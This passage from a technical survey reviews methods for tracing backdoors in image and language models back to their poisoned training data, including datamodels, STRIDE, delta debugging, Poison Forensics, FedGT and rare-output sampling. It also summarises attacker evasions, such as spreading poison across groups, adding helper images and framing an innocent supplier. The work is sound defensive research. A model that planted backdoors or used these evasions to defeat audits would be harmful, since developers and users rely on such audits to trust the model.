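Another method, Representer Points, scores training items using a single trained model. When its main setting was tuned using knowledge of which images were poisoned, it was slightly more precise than the regression at the same recall for 50 poisoned images (99.9% against 96.9%), but much less precise for 20 (68.9% against 95.3%). A real auditor would not have that knowledge. With a setting recommended by its developers, the method's precision was below 1% in both cases.

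These were small models and datasets. If the same constants, from 8 to 48, held for 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 155 million, the search would require training between 54,000 and 326,000 submodels. Each submodel would train on half the corpus on average, which would cost about $29,000 for a 13-billion-parameter model, so the whole search would cost at least about $1.6 billion.

### Searching by group and then by user

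Grouping users can reduce the number of submodels. Lin and colleagues sorted 307,159 Amazon reviewers by the date of their first review into 308 groups of up to 1,000. They poisoned 15 users, ten in one group and five in another. An attacker who opens many accounts in a short time would leave a similar pattern.

They drew each subset by choosing groups at random and then choosing users at random within those groups. One regression on the 308 groups identified the suspicious ones. A second regression included all the groups but only the users inside the suspicious ones, so that it could identify either a whole group or particular users as responsible. Both regressions used the same submodels, so the second needed no further training.

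With 1,588 submodels, one for every 193 users, the search found 60% of the poisoned users with nearly 100% precision. A single regression on all the users, with the same number of submodels, found none. The two-level search could identify the poisoned groups with fewer runs, and that would be enough for an auditor able to read everything 2,000 users wrote. As with splitting a corpus by source, the search would have been harder if the attacker had spread the 15 accounts over 15 groups.

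### When effects do not add up

Many attribution methods make an *additivity assumption*, which is that removing a set of training items changes the result by the sum of the changes from removing each item alone. A version of this assumption can work well for ordinary predictions. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each image, they fitted a *datamodel*, a linear formula that takes the list of training images a classifier saw and predicts how confidently the classifier will recognise that image. On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual average confidence.

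The effects of removing individual documents don't add up to the effect of removing them together when a backdoor depends on a threshold. If a backdoor needs only 125 of 250 poisoned documents, removing any one of them alone has no effect, so the individual effects sum to zero, yet removing all 250 eliminates the backdoor.

Averaging over random subsets avoids this problem only if some subsets are close to the threshold. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that their image backdoor needed roughly ten poisoned images. When the dataset had 50 poisoned images, an inclusion rate of 20% worked well, and the average subset contained ten of them. When it had 20, a rate of 40%, which gives an average of eight per subset, worked better than 60%.

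Suppose the threshold is exactly ten and the dataset has 50 poisoned images. Adding one of them changes the result only if the subset already contains exactly nine of the other 49. This happens in 14% of subsets at an inclusion rate of 20%, in 0.07% at 40%, and in about one in 270,000 at 50%. The average over the four standard rates is about 3.5%, and nearly all of that comes from the lowest rate. Most of the submodels therefore do little except protect against guessing the wrong rate.

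The experimental results are consistent with this calculation. When Lin and colleagues set the inclusion rate to 50% for every subset, they found only 3.2% of the 50 poisoned images using about 6,200 submodels. Real thresholds are less sharp than the one in the calculation, which may be why they found any.

For language models, even the 80% sampling rate could be too low. If a backdoor needed 240 of the 250 poisoned documents that an attacker planted, subsets at that rate would contain only about 200 of them, and practically every submodel would test negative. An auditor would need rates well above 90%, so training each submodel would take nearly as much compute as training the full model.

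Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that additive scores also ignore how examples reinforce or duplicate one another. They instead score a whole set of examples by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without it. This avoids giving near-duplicates full credit twice, but it requires searching over sets instead of simply ranking examples.

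### Using the training examples as probes

Datamodels can also be used to look for a backdoor without a known symptom. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested each submodel on all the training images left out of its subset. A left-out poisoned image contains the trigger and has the attacker's label, so the training data provides the symptom. Other poisoned images in the subset make the submodel more confident of that label, so the poisoned images form a group whose members strongly support one another.

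Khaddaj and colleagues fitted a datamodel for each training image and looked for the group of images with the strongest mutual support. Finding the best group exactly is impractical, so they started with a random group and kept swapping one member for one outsider as long as this increased the group's mutual support. They repeated the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and gave the highest scores to the images that appeared most often in the resulting groups.

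Eight experiments on CIFAR-10 each used between 750 and 5,000 poisoned images and 100,000 submodels. Depending on the experiment, a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one 74% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the top-scoring tenth of the images (a fifth in one experiment) and retraining largely disabled the backdoors. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from as low as 11% to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by two or three percentage points.

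The method also removed many clean images. When 750 images were poisoned, it removed 5,000, so its precision was at most 15%. Another defence, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, which doesn't depend on mass retraining, did slightly better in six of the eight experiments and worse in the other two.

Khaddaj and colleagues had the same problem with inclusion rates in one experiment. With 2,500 poisoned images, each random half of the data contained about 1,250, and the backdoor was already so strong that more poison made no difference. They measured how well the datamodels would separate poisoned from clean images if the true poisoned group were known. The result was only 60.9% with random halves, but 99.3% with random 30% subsets.

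The method also assumes that the trigger affects the model more strongly than any natural pattern that occurs equally often. Khaddaj and colleagues note that adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", although nobody planted that behaviour. A search for mutually supporting examples could flag such natural patterns, and a web corpus contains many, including boilerplate legal notices and song lyrics.

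Applying the method to text would be a much larger job. Every submodel would have to process the whole corpus of 155 million documents, including those left out of its training. The poison would also be far rarer, at about one document in 600,000 instead of at least one image in 67.

### Replacing retraining with adjustments to a finished model

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, keep the random subsets and the sparse regression but avoid training submodels. Their method starts with one finished model and leaves its weights unchanged. For each subset, it learns a small adjustment that imitates the effect of training on that subset. The adjustment takes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, and uses them to shift the scores for the next token:

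adjusted scores = original scores + B(h)·aₖ.

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, B is a small network shared by all the subsets, and aₖ is a set of numbers specific to subset k. Training aims to make each adjustment improve the model's predictions on its own subset, leave predictions on other text nearly unchanged, and have effects that add up across subsets. To trace an answer, the auditor applies each adjustment in turn, records how much it changes the model's loss on that answer, and uses the LASSO to estimate the influence of each training example.

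Dagli and colleagues support this with a recovery lemma from *compressive sensing*, the theory of reconstructing a mostly-zero list of numbers from a few sums. The lemma assumes that effects are exactly additive, that at most k examples have any influence, and that every example belongs to exactly d subsets. It also assumes that examples have little overlap in the subsets they belong to. Specifically, for any group of up to 2k examples, the number of subsets containing at least one of them must be more than five-sixths of d times the group's size. Under these conditions, the measurements determine every influence exactly. Random assignment satisfies the overlap condition with high probability if the number of subsets is a large enough multiple of k·ln(n/k), where n is the number of examples.

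The largest experiment used 1,000 subsets for about n = 11.4 million training examples. For k = 50, k·ln(n/k) is about 617. Dagli and colleagues cite this as a sign that 1,000 subsets are enough, although the formula leaves out a constant. For k = 250 poisoned documents, the formula gives about 2,700, so 1,000 subsets would probably be too few even if every effect were additive.

The researchers tested how well the estimated influences predicted the effects of training on random subsets, using 500 test texts. For four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, the average rank correlation was between 0.16 and 0.18. The best rival method reached 0.14 to 0.16 on the three smaller models and was too slow to finish on the largest. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation, so the estimates are poor predictions of the effects of changing the training data.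 But the largest model took only 9.9 hours on one H100 chip, which would cost about $27 at October's rental price.

The effects are additive partly because the method trains for additivity. Without that training objective, the correlations fell to between 0.09 and 0.11. Dagli and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of additivity may not hold for some kinds of memorisation.

Their closest experiment to a search for poison was a search for leaked test questions. They fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on web text mixed with 22, 45 or 68 problems from the MATH benchmark, each copied 100 times. These models solved 82% to 90% of the leaked problems and 10% to 12% of the others. A leaked problem counted as found if an attribution method placed its training copy among the 100 highest or 100 lowest scores. LoGRA, which compares the changes that different texts would make to a model's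 weights, found 62.1% of the leaked problems across nine models. STRIDE alone found 32.6% across the seven models they tested it on, and the two methods together found 74.2% on those seven.

The gain from combining them doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison, because the figures cover different sets of models and the combination can flag twice as many examples. Even a successful search left about 200 candidates to check for each problem. A text-similarity model found 91.9% of the copies without using the trained model, because the leaked problem and its copy had identical wording.

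Finding a backdoor's training data would be harder. Poisoned documents may share nothing with the symptom except the trigger, and an attacker need not repeat any of them 100 times. Each subset in the leak experiment also contained only about 1% of the data, because each example belonged to 10 of the 1,000 subsets. If 250 documents were poisoned, a subset of that size would contain two or three of them, far too few for a submodel trained from scratch to learn the backdoor.

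STRIDE might still get a signal from so few poisoned documents, because the finished model already has the backdoor. An adjustment that makes the model slightly better at predicting two or three of them might also make it slightly more likely to produce gibberish after the trigger. If so, the method would avoid the threshold that makes small pools useless for ordinary submodels. Dagli and colleagues did not test it on a planted backdoor, and a correlation of 0.17 on ordinary text gives little indication of whether it would work. An auditor could test this with fairly little compute by planting a backdoor in a small model and checking whether STRIDE ranks the known poisoned documents highest.

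## Experiments that test whole groups of data or contributors

Lin and colleagues' search was non-adaptive, but software engineers have long used adaptive search to find the part of an input that makes a program crash. Researchers have built two group searches specifically to find poison. One sorts a training set into clusters of similar examples, and the other pools the contributions of organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that train a model together.

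### Delta debugging

*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes *delta debugging*, a method that removes chunks of a failing input until only the part that causes the failure is left. In the paper's case study, the Mozilla web browser crashed after a series of 95 user actions. The method cut the series to three actions and reduced 896 lines of HTML to the one line that caused the crash. This took 139 automated runs, or 35 minutes on a 500 MHz PC, according to Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an author's version of the article.

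The search begins by splitting the input into two chunks and running the program on each one alone. If one chunk is enough to cause the failure, the search discards the other and starts again on the smaller input. If neither is enough, it splits the input into four chunks. It tries each chunk alone, then tries removing each chunk and keeping the rest. If the failure still occurs without a chunk, the search drops that chunk permanently. When no chunk can be removed this way, it doubles the number of chunks. It stops when every chunk is a single item and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

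To search training data this way, an auditor would train a submodel on the remaining documents and check it for the symptom, rather than run a program and check for a crash.

Zeller gives two examples with eight items. If item 7 causes the failure by itself, the search finds it in five tests: items 1 to 4 (no failure), 5 to 8 (failure), 5 and 6 (no failure), 7 and 8 (failure), and 7 alone (failure). If the failure needs items 1, 7 and 8 together, the search takes 19 tests. No half or quarter of the input contains all three, so the search makes no progress until the eighth test, which removes items 3 and 4. Removing the items one at a time, and putting back any that the failure needed, would take eight tests.

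With a single culprit, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so 155 million documents would require at most 56 tests, two in each of 28 rounds. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of items, because after each successful removal the search retries chunks that it could not remove before. The same 155 million documents would then require on the order of 10^16 training runs.

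*WDD* (2024) discusses a later variant, ProbDD, whose worst case grows only in proportion to the number of items, which could still mean more than a hundred million training runs. ProbDD also assumes that whether an item is removable doesn't depend on which others remain. Programs often violate this assumption, since a line that defines a variable is removable only once every line that uses it is gone. Poisoned documents violate it too, because a backdoor survives the loss of one document only while enough of the others remain.

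### When many different sets can cause the backdoor

*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind delta debugging. *Monotonicity* means that if a set of items causes the failure, any larger set containing it does too. *Unambiguity* means that if two sets each cause the failure, the items they share also cause it. *Consistency* means that every test gives a definite answer.

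A backdoor with a threshold is ambiguous in this sense. Suppose an attacker planted 250 poisoned documents and any 125 are enough to create the backdoor. Two submodels, each trained on a different half, would both have the backdoor even though they share no poisoned documents. Delta debugging would return one half and discard the other along with the clean documents. If the auditor deleted only that half, the other would still create the backdoor, and the auditor would have to search again.

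Monotonicity fails when an effect depends on the share of poison in the data, because adding clean documents weakens it. Training runs can also be inconsistent. Changing only the random seed strongly affected the SilentCall results.

Delta debugging can also return items that are not faulty. In Tao and Xue's example, an eight-line program prints "Line 10" where it should print "Line 7". The search returns the faulty line and also the opening line, because the program can't run without it. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor needed many clean lists of numbers, so delta debugging would keep many of those lists as part of the cause.

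Tao and Xue's own method saves tests by assuming monotonicity where it seems to hold, meaning that if a set didn't cause the failure, its subsets shouldn't either. The method can then skip those subsets, and it does so more often when earlier results have fitted the assumption. In their benchmarks, the method cut processing time by 59% compared with CHISEL, an existing tool. Skipping tests would be especially valuable if each one were a training run.

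### Tracing one attack back to its data

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) introduces a group search for poisoned training data. The search starts from one observed attack, such as a misclassified photo containing a trigger. The auditor needs the model, its full training set and the exact input that produced the wrong answer.

Shan and colleagues describe poisoning as a group effect, because an attack needs a critical mass of poisoned examples. They scored training images one at a time with influence functions, a standard attribution method, and got both precision and recall below 69% on a CIFAR-10 backdoor. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

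One method tests groups of similar training examples rather than random groups. For each example, it estimates how the weights in the model's last layer would change if the model unlearned that example. Poisoned examples from the same attack tend to produce similar changes. In each round, the method applies k-means clustering to these estimates to divide the remaining suspect examples into two groups.

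The auditor then tests a cluster by making the model *unlearn* it. Shan and colleagues do this by fine-tuning the finished model to minimise

Σ_(cluster) ℓ(F(x), uniform) + Σ_(all other data) ℓ(F(x), y),

where F(x) is the model's prediction for example x, y is the example's label in the training set, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from its target. The first sum trains the model to give every label equal probability on the cluster's examples, as if it had never learned anything from them. The second sum preserves what it learned from everything else.

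Next, the auditor replays the attack. If the model is at least as confident in the attacker's label as before, the auditor clears the cluster and divides only the remaining suspects in the next round. The search ends when the auditor can't divide or clear any more suspects.

In an experiment with a backdoor called BadNet, the poisoned model's average loss on the attacker's label was 0.09, which corresponds to a confidence of about 91%. Unlearning a clean cluster raised this confidence to about 98%, while unlearning a poisoned cluster lowered it to about 0.1%.

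Shan and colleagues tested six attacks. BadNet adds a yellow square to images, Trojan uses a trigger optimised to affect the model strongly, and Physical Backdoor uses eyeglasses in photos of faces. All three give the poisoned images false labels. Malware Backdoor uses a pattern of program features as its trigger and leaves the labels correct. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew slightly alter correctly labelled images so that the model misclassifies one particular photo, which needs no trigger.

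| Attack and dataset | Poisoned examples (approximate) | Share of data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNet, ImageNet | 128,000 | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan, VGGFace | 262,000 | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical Backdoor, Wenger Face | 76 | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Malware Backdoor, EMBER | 6,000 | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |
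| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | 12,800 | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope, ImageNet | 128 | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |

Each row averages 1,000 searches, and the times are for one machine with a single Nvidia Titan X chip. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% in every case. Spectral Signatures, a detector that scores examples individually, did nearly as well on BadNet but had a precision of only 2.1% on Malware Backdoor.

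The poisoned examples that the search missed also seem to have been the least harmful. For Physical Backdoor, removing the missed examples from the training data lowered the attack success rate by 0.08%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples lowered it by 1.02%.

A model can produce strange outputs without being poisoned, either because it is simply wrong or because someone altered an input to fool it. Shan and colleagues reasoned that such errors depend on many details of the model, so unlearning any large part of the data should disturb them. If they can't clear either cluster in the first round, they conclude that poison wasn't responsible. They tested this rule on ordinary errors and on inputs altered by four methods, and never wrongly attributed an error to the training data.

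### How much of the work the clusters do

The BadNet search on CIFAR-10 took an average of 3.2 rounds, with at most two unlearning tests in each. An auditor who knows nothing else about the images would need at least 23,400 yes-or-no tests to find 5,000 poisoned images among 50,000, according to the counting bound. The clustering therefore provided nearly all the information, and the tests only had to show which cluster to clear.

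Splitting the dataset into random halves would fail here because each half would contain about 2,500 poisoned images, and retraining on either half alone would mean using data that was still 10% poisoned. Lin and colleagues' image backdoor still worked with only about 25 poisoned images, so the backdoor here would probably survive the removal of either half. The auditor could not then tell the halves apart and might clear 2,500 poisoned images.

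Shan and colleagues' theoretical argument shows what the test can establish. Let α be the clean share of the data before the auditor removes a cluster and α⁻ the clean share afterwards. Let P and P⁻ be the model's average loss on attack inputs before and after the removal, so a lower value means a stronger attack. If training always finds the best possible model for its data, then

(α − α⁻)(P − P⁻) ≥ 0.

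If removing the cluster makes the attack stronger, P⁻ is lower than P, so α⁻ can't be higher than α. The cluster is therefore no more poisoned than the whole dataset, but it may still contain poison. Suppose a poor clustering of the CIFAR-10 data puts 30,000 clean images and 1,000 poisoned ones in one cluster. Removing it would raise the poisoned share of the remaining data from 10% to 21% and probably strengthen the attack. The auditor would then clear the cluster, including its 1,000 poisoned images.

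Shan and colleagues report that the less responsible cluster contained only clean data in practice. But recall was slightly below 100%, so the searches must have classified a few poisoned examples as clean.

The inequality is also uninformative if the attack's strength doesn't change, because P − P⁻ is then zero. This may happen with language models, since Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean text makes little difference to a backdoor. Removing a clean cluster might therefore leave the attack's strength unchanged, and small random changes during unlearning could then determine whether the auditor clears the cluster. A practical test would need to allow a small drop in strength, and the size of that allowance would depend on how noisy unlearning is.

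### Rare poison and evasive attackers

Four of the nine experiments used 10% poison. The share in the corpus of 155 million documents is about 62,000 times lower.

The closest experiment to that setting used Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, with only about five of 50,000 images poisoned. The poisoned images were harder to separate because they lay in the gaps between clusters of clean images. The search took 10.7 rounds on average, so each round ruled out a little over half of the remaining images. At that rate, narrowing 155 million documents to 250 would take about 16 rounds.

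That estimate is optimistic. This attack needed only five images because it targeted a single photo and the attacker knew how the model represented images. Broader attacks need more poisoned examples. A web corpus also varies far more than CIFAR-10, so early rounds would probably split the data by language or separate computer code from prose. The search would work only if all or most of the poisoned documents stayed together through these splits. Shan and colleagues tested image and malware classifiers but no language models.

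The cost might still be manageable. Computing how each document would affect the last layer takes one forward pass through the corpus, which is about a third of the computing needed for training. For a 13-billion-parameter model that cost $58,000 to train, that would cost about $19,000. Unlearning would cost more. Its formula covers the whole training set, and a language model may read each document only once during training, so one full pass of fine-tuning would cost about as much as retraining. Two passes in each of 16 rounds would bring the total to about $1.9 million, well below the $300 million for an ideal document-by-document search. Fine-tuning on a sample of the data would be cheaper, but no one knows how small the sample could be.

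Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the training data, the model and the tracing method. In one test, the attacker added "helper" images to fill the gap between clean and poisoned clusters. With 10,000 helpers, precision against Trojan fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%. When the attacker disguised the Bullseye Polytope images as clean ones, precision fell only to 96%, while the attack's success rate fell from 86% to 9%.

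Other evasions weakened the attack less but did little to hide it. When the attacker tried to split the Trojan images into two clusters, the attack still worked about 97% of the time, and precision and recall both stayed near 97%. Shan and colleagues suggest that examples with the same trigger and target affect the model too similarly to be moved far apart. Even when the attacker poisoned half the data, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%.

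An attacker might try to frame an innocent supplier by crafting an input that leads the search to that supplier's data. Shan and colleagues didn't test this, and they recommend that a person confirm the search's result before anyone acts on it.

### Group testing in federated learning

In *federated learning*, participants called clients train copies of a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a server, which averages them. Hospitals can train a diagnostic model this way without exchanging patient records. A client's update can still reveal something about its data, so many systems use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. This protects honest clients' data, but it also hides the update of any client that trains on poisoned data.

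*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) uses group testing to find malicious clients without showing the server any individual update. It assigns the clients to overlapping groups, and the server receives one combined update from each group. The server tests each combined model for signs of poison and uses a decoding rule to identify the clients that are probably responsible. It then excludes those clients and continues training with the rest.

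A small example from the paper has five clients and two groups, where 1 means that a client belongs to the group.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Group B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the tests make no errors and each client has a one-in-five chance of being malicious. If only group A tests positive, clients 2, 3 and 5 are innocent because they belong to group B, which tested negative. Clients 1 and 4 remain suspects, each with a 56% chance of being malicious, and no decoder can distinguish them because they belong to the same groups. If both groups test positive, client 2 is the most likely to be malicious because it belongs to both, with a 66% chance compared with 32% for each of the others.

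The overlaps also affect privacy, because the server can add and subtract the groups' updates. If one group held clients 1, 2 and 3 and another held only clients 1 and 2, the difference between their sums would be client 3's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues show that privacy depends on the smallest number of clients whose updates the server can isolate by combining groups. In the five-client example that number is three, so the clients have the same privacy as under secure aggregation with three clients. Putting all clients in a single group would give the most privacy but prevent the server from identifying anyone, while groups of one would let it test each client individually but remove the privacy that aggregation provides.

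### Finding up to five malicious clients among fifteen

The main experiments used 15 clients in eight groups of four, so each client belonged to about two groups. This gave clients the same privacy as secure aggregation with four clients instead of 15. The server tested the groups only once, early in training, which roughly doubled the communication in that round. Another experiment used 30 clients in 12 groups of six, which gave them the same privacy as secure aggregation with six clients.

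In their own data, the malicious clients labelled some horses as deer on CIFAR-10 and some melanomas as harmless moles on ISIC2019, a set of skin images. To test the groups, the server compared how their combined models differed and how well each recognised the affected class in 100 trusted images. It sorted the groups into clusters, treated the cluster with the highest accuracy as clean and marked the others positive. For these attacks, the group tests were wrong 9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 20% of the time on ISIC2019.

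Xhemrishi and colleagues tried two decoding rules. The first estimates the number of malicious clients from the number of groups that test negative, then removes that many clients, starting with the most suspicious. The second removes every client whose estimated odds of being malicious exceed a cutoff. With five malicious clients and no defence, the CIFAR-10 model classified nearly 40% of horses as deer. The first rule reduced this to 18.3% and the second to 5.3%. RFA, an earlier defence that gives less weight to unusual updates without identifying malicious clients, reduced it to 25.2%.

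Neither rule identified the malicious clients very accurately. Xhemrishi and colleagues report a combined error score equal to half the share of clients misclassified. On CIFAR-10, the scores mean that the fixed-number rule misclassified about 2.6 of the 15 clients on average and the cutoff rule about 4.1. The cutoff rule still protected the model better because it accepts more false alarms to miss fewer malicious clients. Removing an innocent client wastes some data, which does less damage than leaving a malicious one in.

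Better decoding couldn't eliminate these errors. There are 3,003 ways to choose five malicious clients from 15, but eight yes-or-no tests can produce only 256 sequences of results, so even with perfect tests, no decoder could identify all five more than about 9% of the time. Tests that count the malicious clients in each group might do better. If the counts were reliable, eight tests on groups of four could produce up to 390,625 sequences of results. Xhemrishi and colleagues noticed that combined models from groups with the same number of malicious clients tend to resemble one another, but their decoder uses only whether a group tested positive.

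Unusual data can also make an innocent client look malicious. In the first version of *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) used a simpler group test and included runs with no malicious clients. In those runs on ISIC2019, the defence still reduced the share of melanomas misclassified as moles from 25.9% to 16.9%. It must have done this by removing innocent clients whose data made the model worse, so a hospital's removal would be poor evidence that it had sabotaged the model.

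### Why federated learning suits pooled tests

Pooled tests take much less computation in federated learning than in a corpus search. The clients have already trained on their data, so the server can form a pool by adding up their updates and test it on 100 images. In a corpus search, testing a new pool of documents requires training or fine-tuning another model.

Tests on groups of clients are also more sensitive than tests on pools of documents. Each CIFAR-10 client held about 3,300 images, and a malicious client mislabelled all of its horse images. One malicious client in a group of four is usually enough to affect the combined model, whereas a backdoor in a language model may need more than 100 poisoned documents. All of a client's poisoned examples also enter or leave a pool together. An attacker's documents in a corpus can be grouped this way only if they share a known source.

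The attacks in these experiments were also easy to see, because the poisoned models misclassified ordinary photos of horses. A backdoored model would classify the server's 100 trusted images correctly, so comparing accuracy would not show which groups were malicious. Xhemrishi and colleagues point out that their method can use any group test, so a server that knew the trigger could add it to the trusted images and measure each group's attack success rate. Without the trigger, the server would face the same problem as an auditor who trains submodels on documents.

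Pooling saves few tests at this scale, since eight group tests replace 15 individual ones. Its main purpose is privacy, so a developer who already holds the data from 15 suppliers could test each supplier separately. Pooling would save many more tests if there were thousands of suppliers and only a few were malicious. Xhemrishi and colleagues designed their method for fewer than 50 clients, because their decoder's computation grows exponentially with the number of group tests. They suggest faster approximate decoders for larger systems but did not test them at that scale.

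## Sampling experiments on rare model outputs

An auditor with no symptom to test for could try to find one by sampling the finished model until it misbehaves. For a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion output, random sampling takes about three billion queries, which would cost about $180,000 at $60 per million queries. Two older statistical methods, importance sampling and multilevel splitting, can take far fewer queries. Both steer the sampling toward the rare output and then correct for the steering, so they also estimate how likely the output is.

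An output can be rare because few prompts cause it or because the model rarely gives it in response to a particular prompt. Outputs caused by a hidden trigger are rare in the first way, but researchers have tested these methods on both kinds.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q that favours the rare event, instead of from the ordinary distribution p. Each input x on which the event occurs counts as p(x)/q(x), every other input counts as zero, and the estimate is the average over all draws. The estimate equals the event's true probability on average if q can produce every input that causes the event.

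Suppose each prompt begins with one of 100,000 equally likely words, exactly one of which makes the model misbehave. The true probability of misbehavior is 10^-5, and 1,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of including the trigger word. An auditor who suspects 100 particular words could draw half the prompts from that shortlist and half from the full list. If the trigger is on the shortlist, it will appear in about five of 1,000 prompts on average. This sampling makes the trigger about 500 times as likely, so the auditor corrects for it by counting each hit as about 1/500, or 0.002. With five hits, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.002/1,000, which equals the true value of 10^-5.

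If the trigger isn't on the shortlist, 99.5% of such audits find nothing and return an estimate of zero. Nearly all the rest find the trigger once and return 0.002, which is 200 times too high. The estimates are still correct on average, but no single audit comes close to the true value. An estimate of zero may therefore mean only that the shortlist missed the trigger.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare event through a series of easier ones and estimates its probability by multiplying the probabilities of getting from each level to the next. It needs a score that measures how close each sample came to the rare event.

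Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often random prompts make a model generate at least 20,000 tokens. One run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 began with 1,000 random prompts, a tenth of which produced 878 tokens or more. They kept those 100 prompts and changed them slightly at random, keeping a change only if the output still reached 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. A tenth of this new set reached 1,719 tokens, and a tenth of the next set reached 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% reached 20,000. This gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000.

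The run took 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one such output. The advantage is larger for rarer outputs. For an output ten times as rare, the method needs one more level, or 900 more queries, while random sampling needs ten times as many queries. In four cases common enough to check by random sampling, the two methods agreed.

Eshra and colleagues generated 40-token prompts from random numbers and the token embeddings of a language model (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it). The prompts looked nothing like ordinary requests, and the results depended heavily on which model supplied the embeddings. One Nvidia model reached 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own embeddings but on only 0.93% of those built from a small Qwen model's embeddings. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare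 models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in normal use.

### Rare next tokens in small transformers

Webb and colleagues used multilevel splitting on image classifiers in 2019. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem in language models and called it *low-probability estimation*. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal strings, Spanish words and fragments of Python code. The rare event was that the model ranked a particular token as the most likely next token.

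To measure the true probabilities of output tokens, the researchers ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and allowed each estimation method only 2^16 (65,536) model calls. With that budget, random sampling has less than a 1% chance of producing a token whose probability is one in ten million at least once.

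Two of the methods use importance sampling. The simpler one favours input tokens that tend to raise the target's *logit*, the score by which the model ranks possible next tokens, and it chooses the token at each position independently. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, and visits input x with a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(M(x)/T),

where M(x) is the target's logit and T controls how strongly the walk favours high logits. The walk can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

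The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations without looking for an input that produces the target. One records the final activations on n random inputs and splits each into a component along a direction that matters for the target and a remainder. It then pairs every component with every remainder, as if the two were independent, and counts how many of the n² combinations would rank the target first. With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and uses the curve's tail as the estimate.

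Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than the recombination method, which was more accurate than the bell curve method. The bell curve method did barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate, which is about the best that random sampling can do when no sample produces the target. Of the two importance sampling methods, the random walk did better on larger models and the simpler one did better on smaller models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

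Importance sampling still has to find an input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, yet the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Extrapolation might similarly indicate a backdoor whose trigger no search could find. But the auditor would then have only a probability, and testing submodels requires a prompt.

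### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and tokens but objected to the scoring. For a true probability p and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton's loss is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. To keep the losses finite, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A real auditor would not know those probabilities.

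Parulekar and Liu replaced this loss with

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = e,

which stays finite at zero because of the small constant ε. They weight the result so that errors on rare and common tokens count about equally. A higher α penalises underestimates more heavily. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor cost about the same, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives the original loss.

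They also developed a splitting method that searches over activations instead of text. It fits a probability distribution to the activations that random inputs produce, then draws a population of artificial activations from it. Each activation's score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. At each level, the method discards the activations with the lowest scores, copies the rest and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the current threshold. When an activation's score reaches zero, the model would output the target.

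With α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor who mainly fears missing a dangerous behaviour might reasonably prefer the recombination method.

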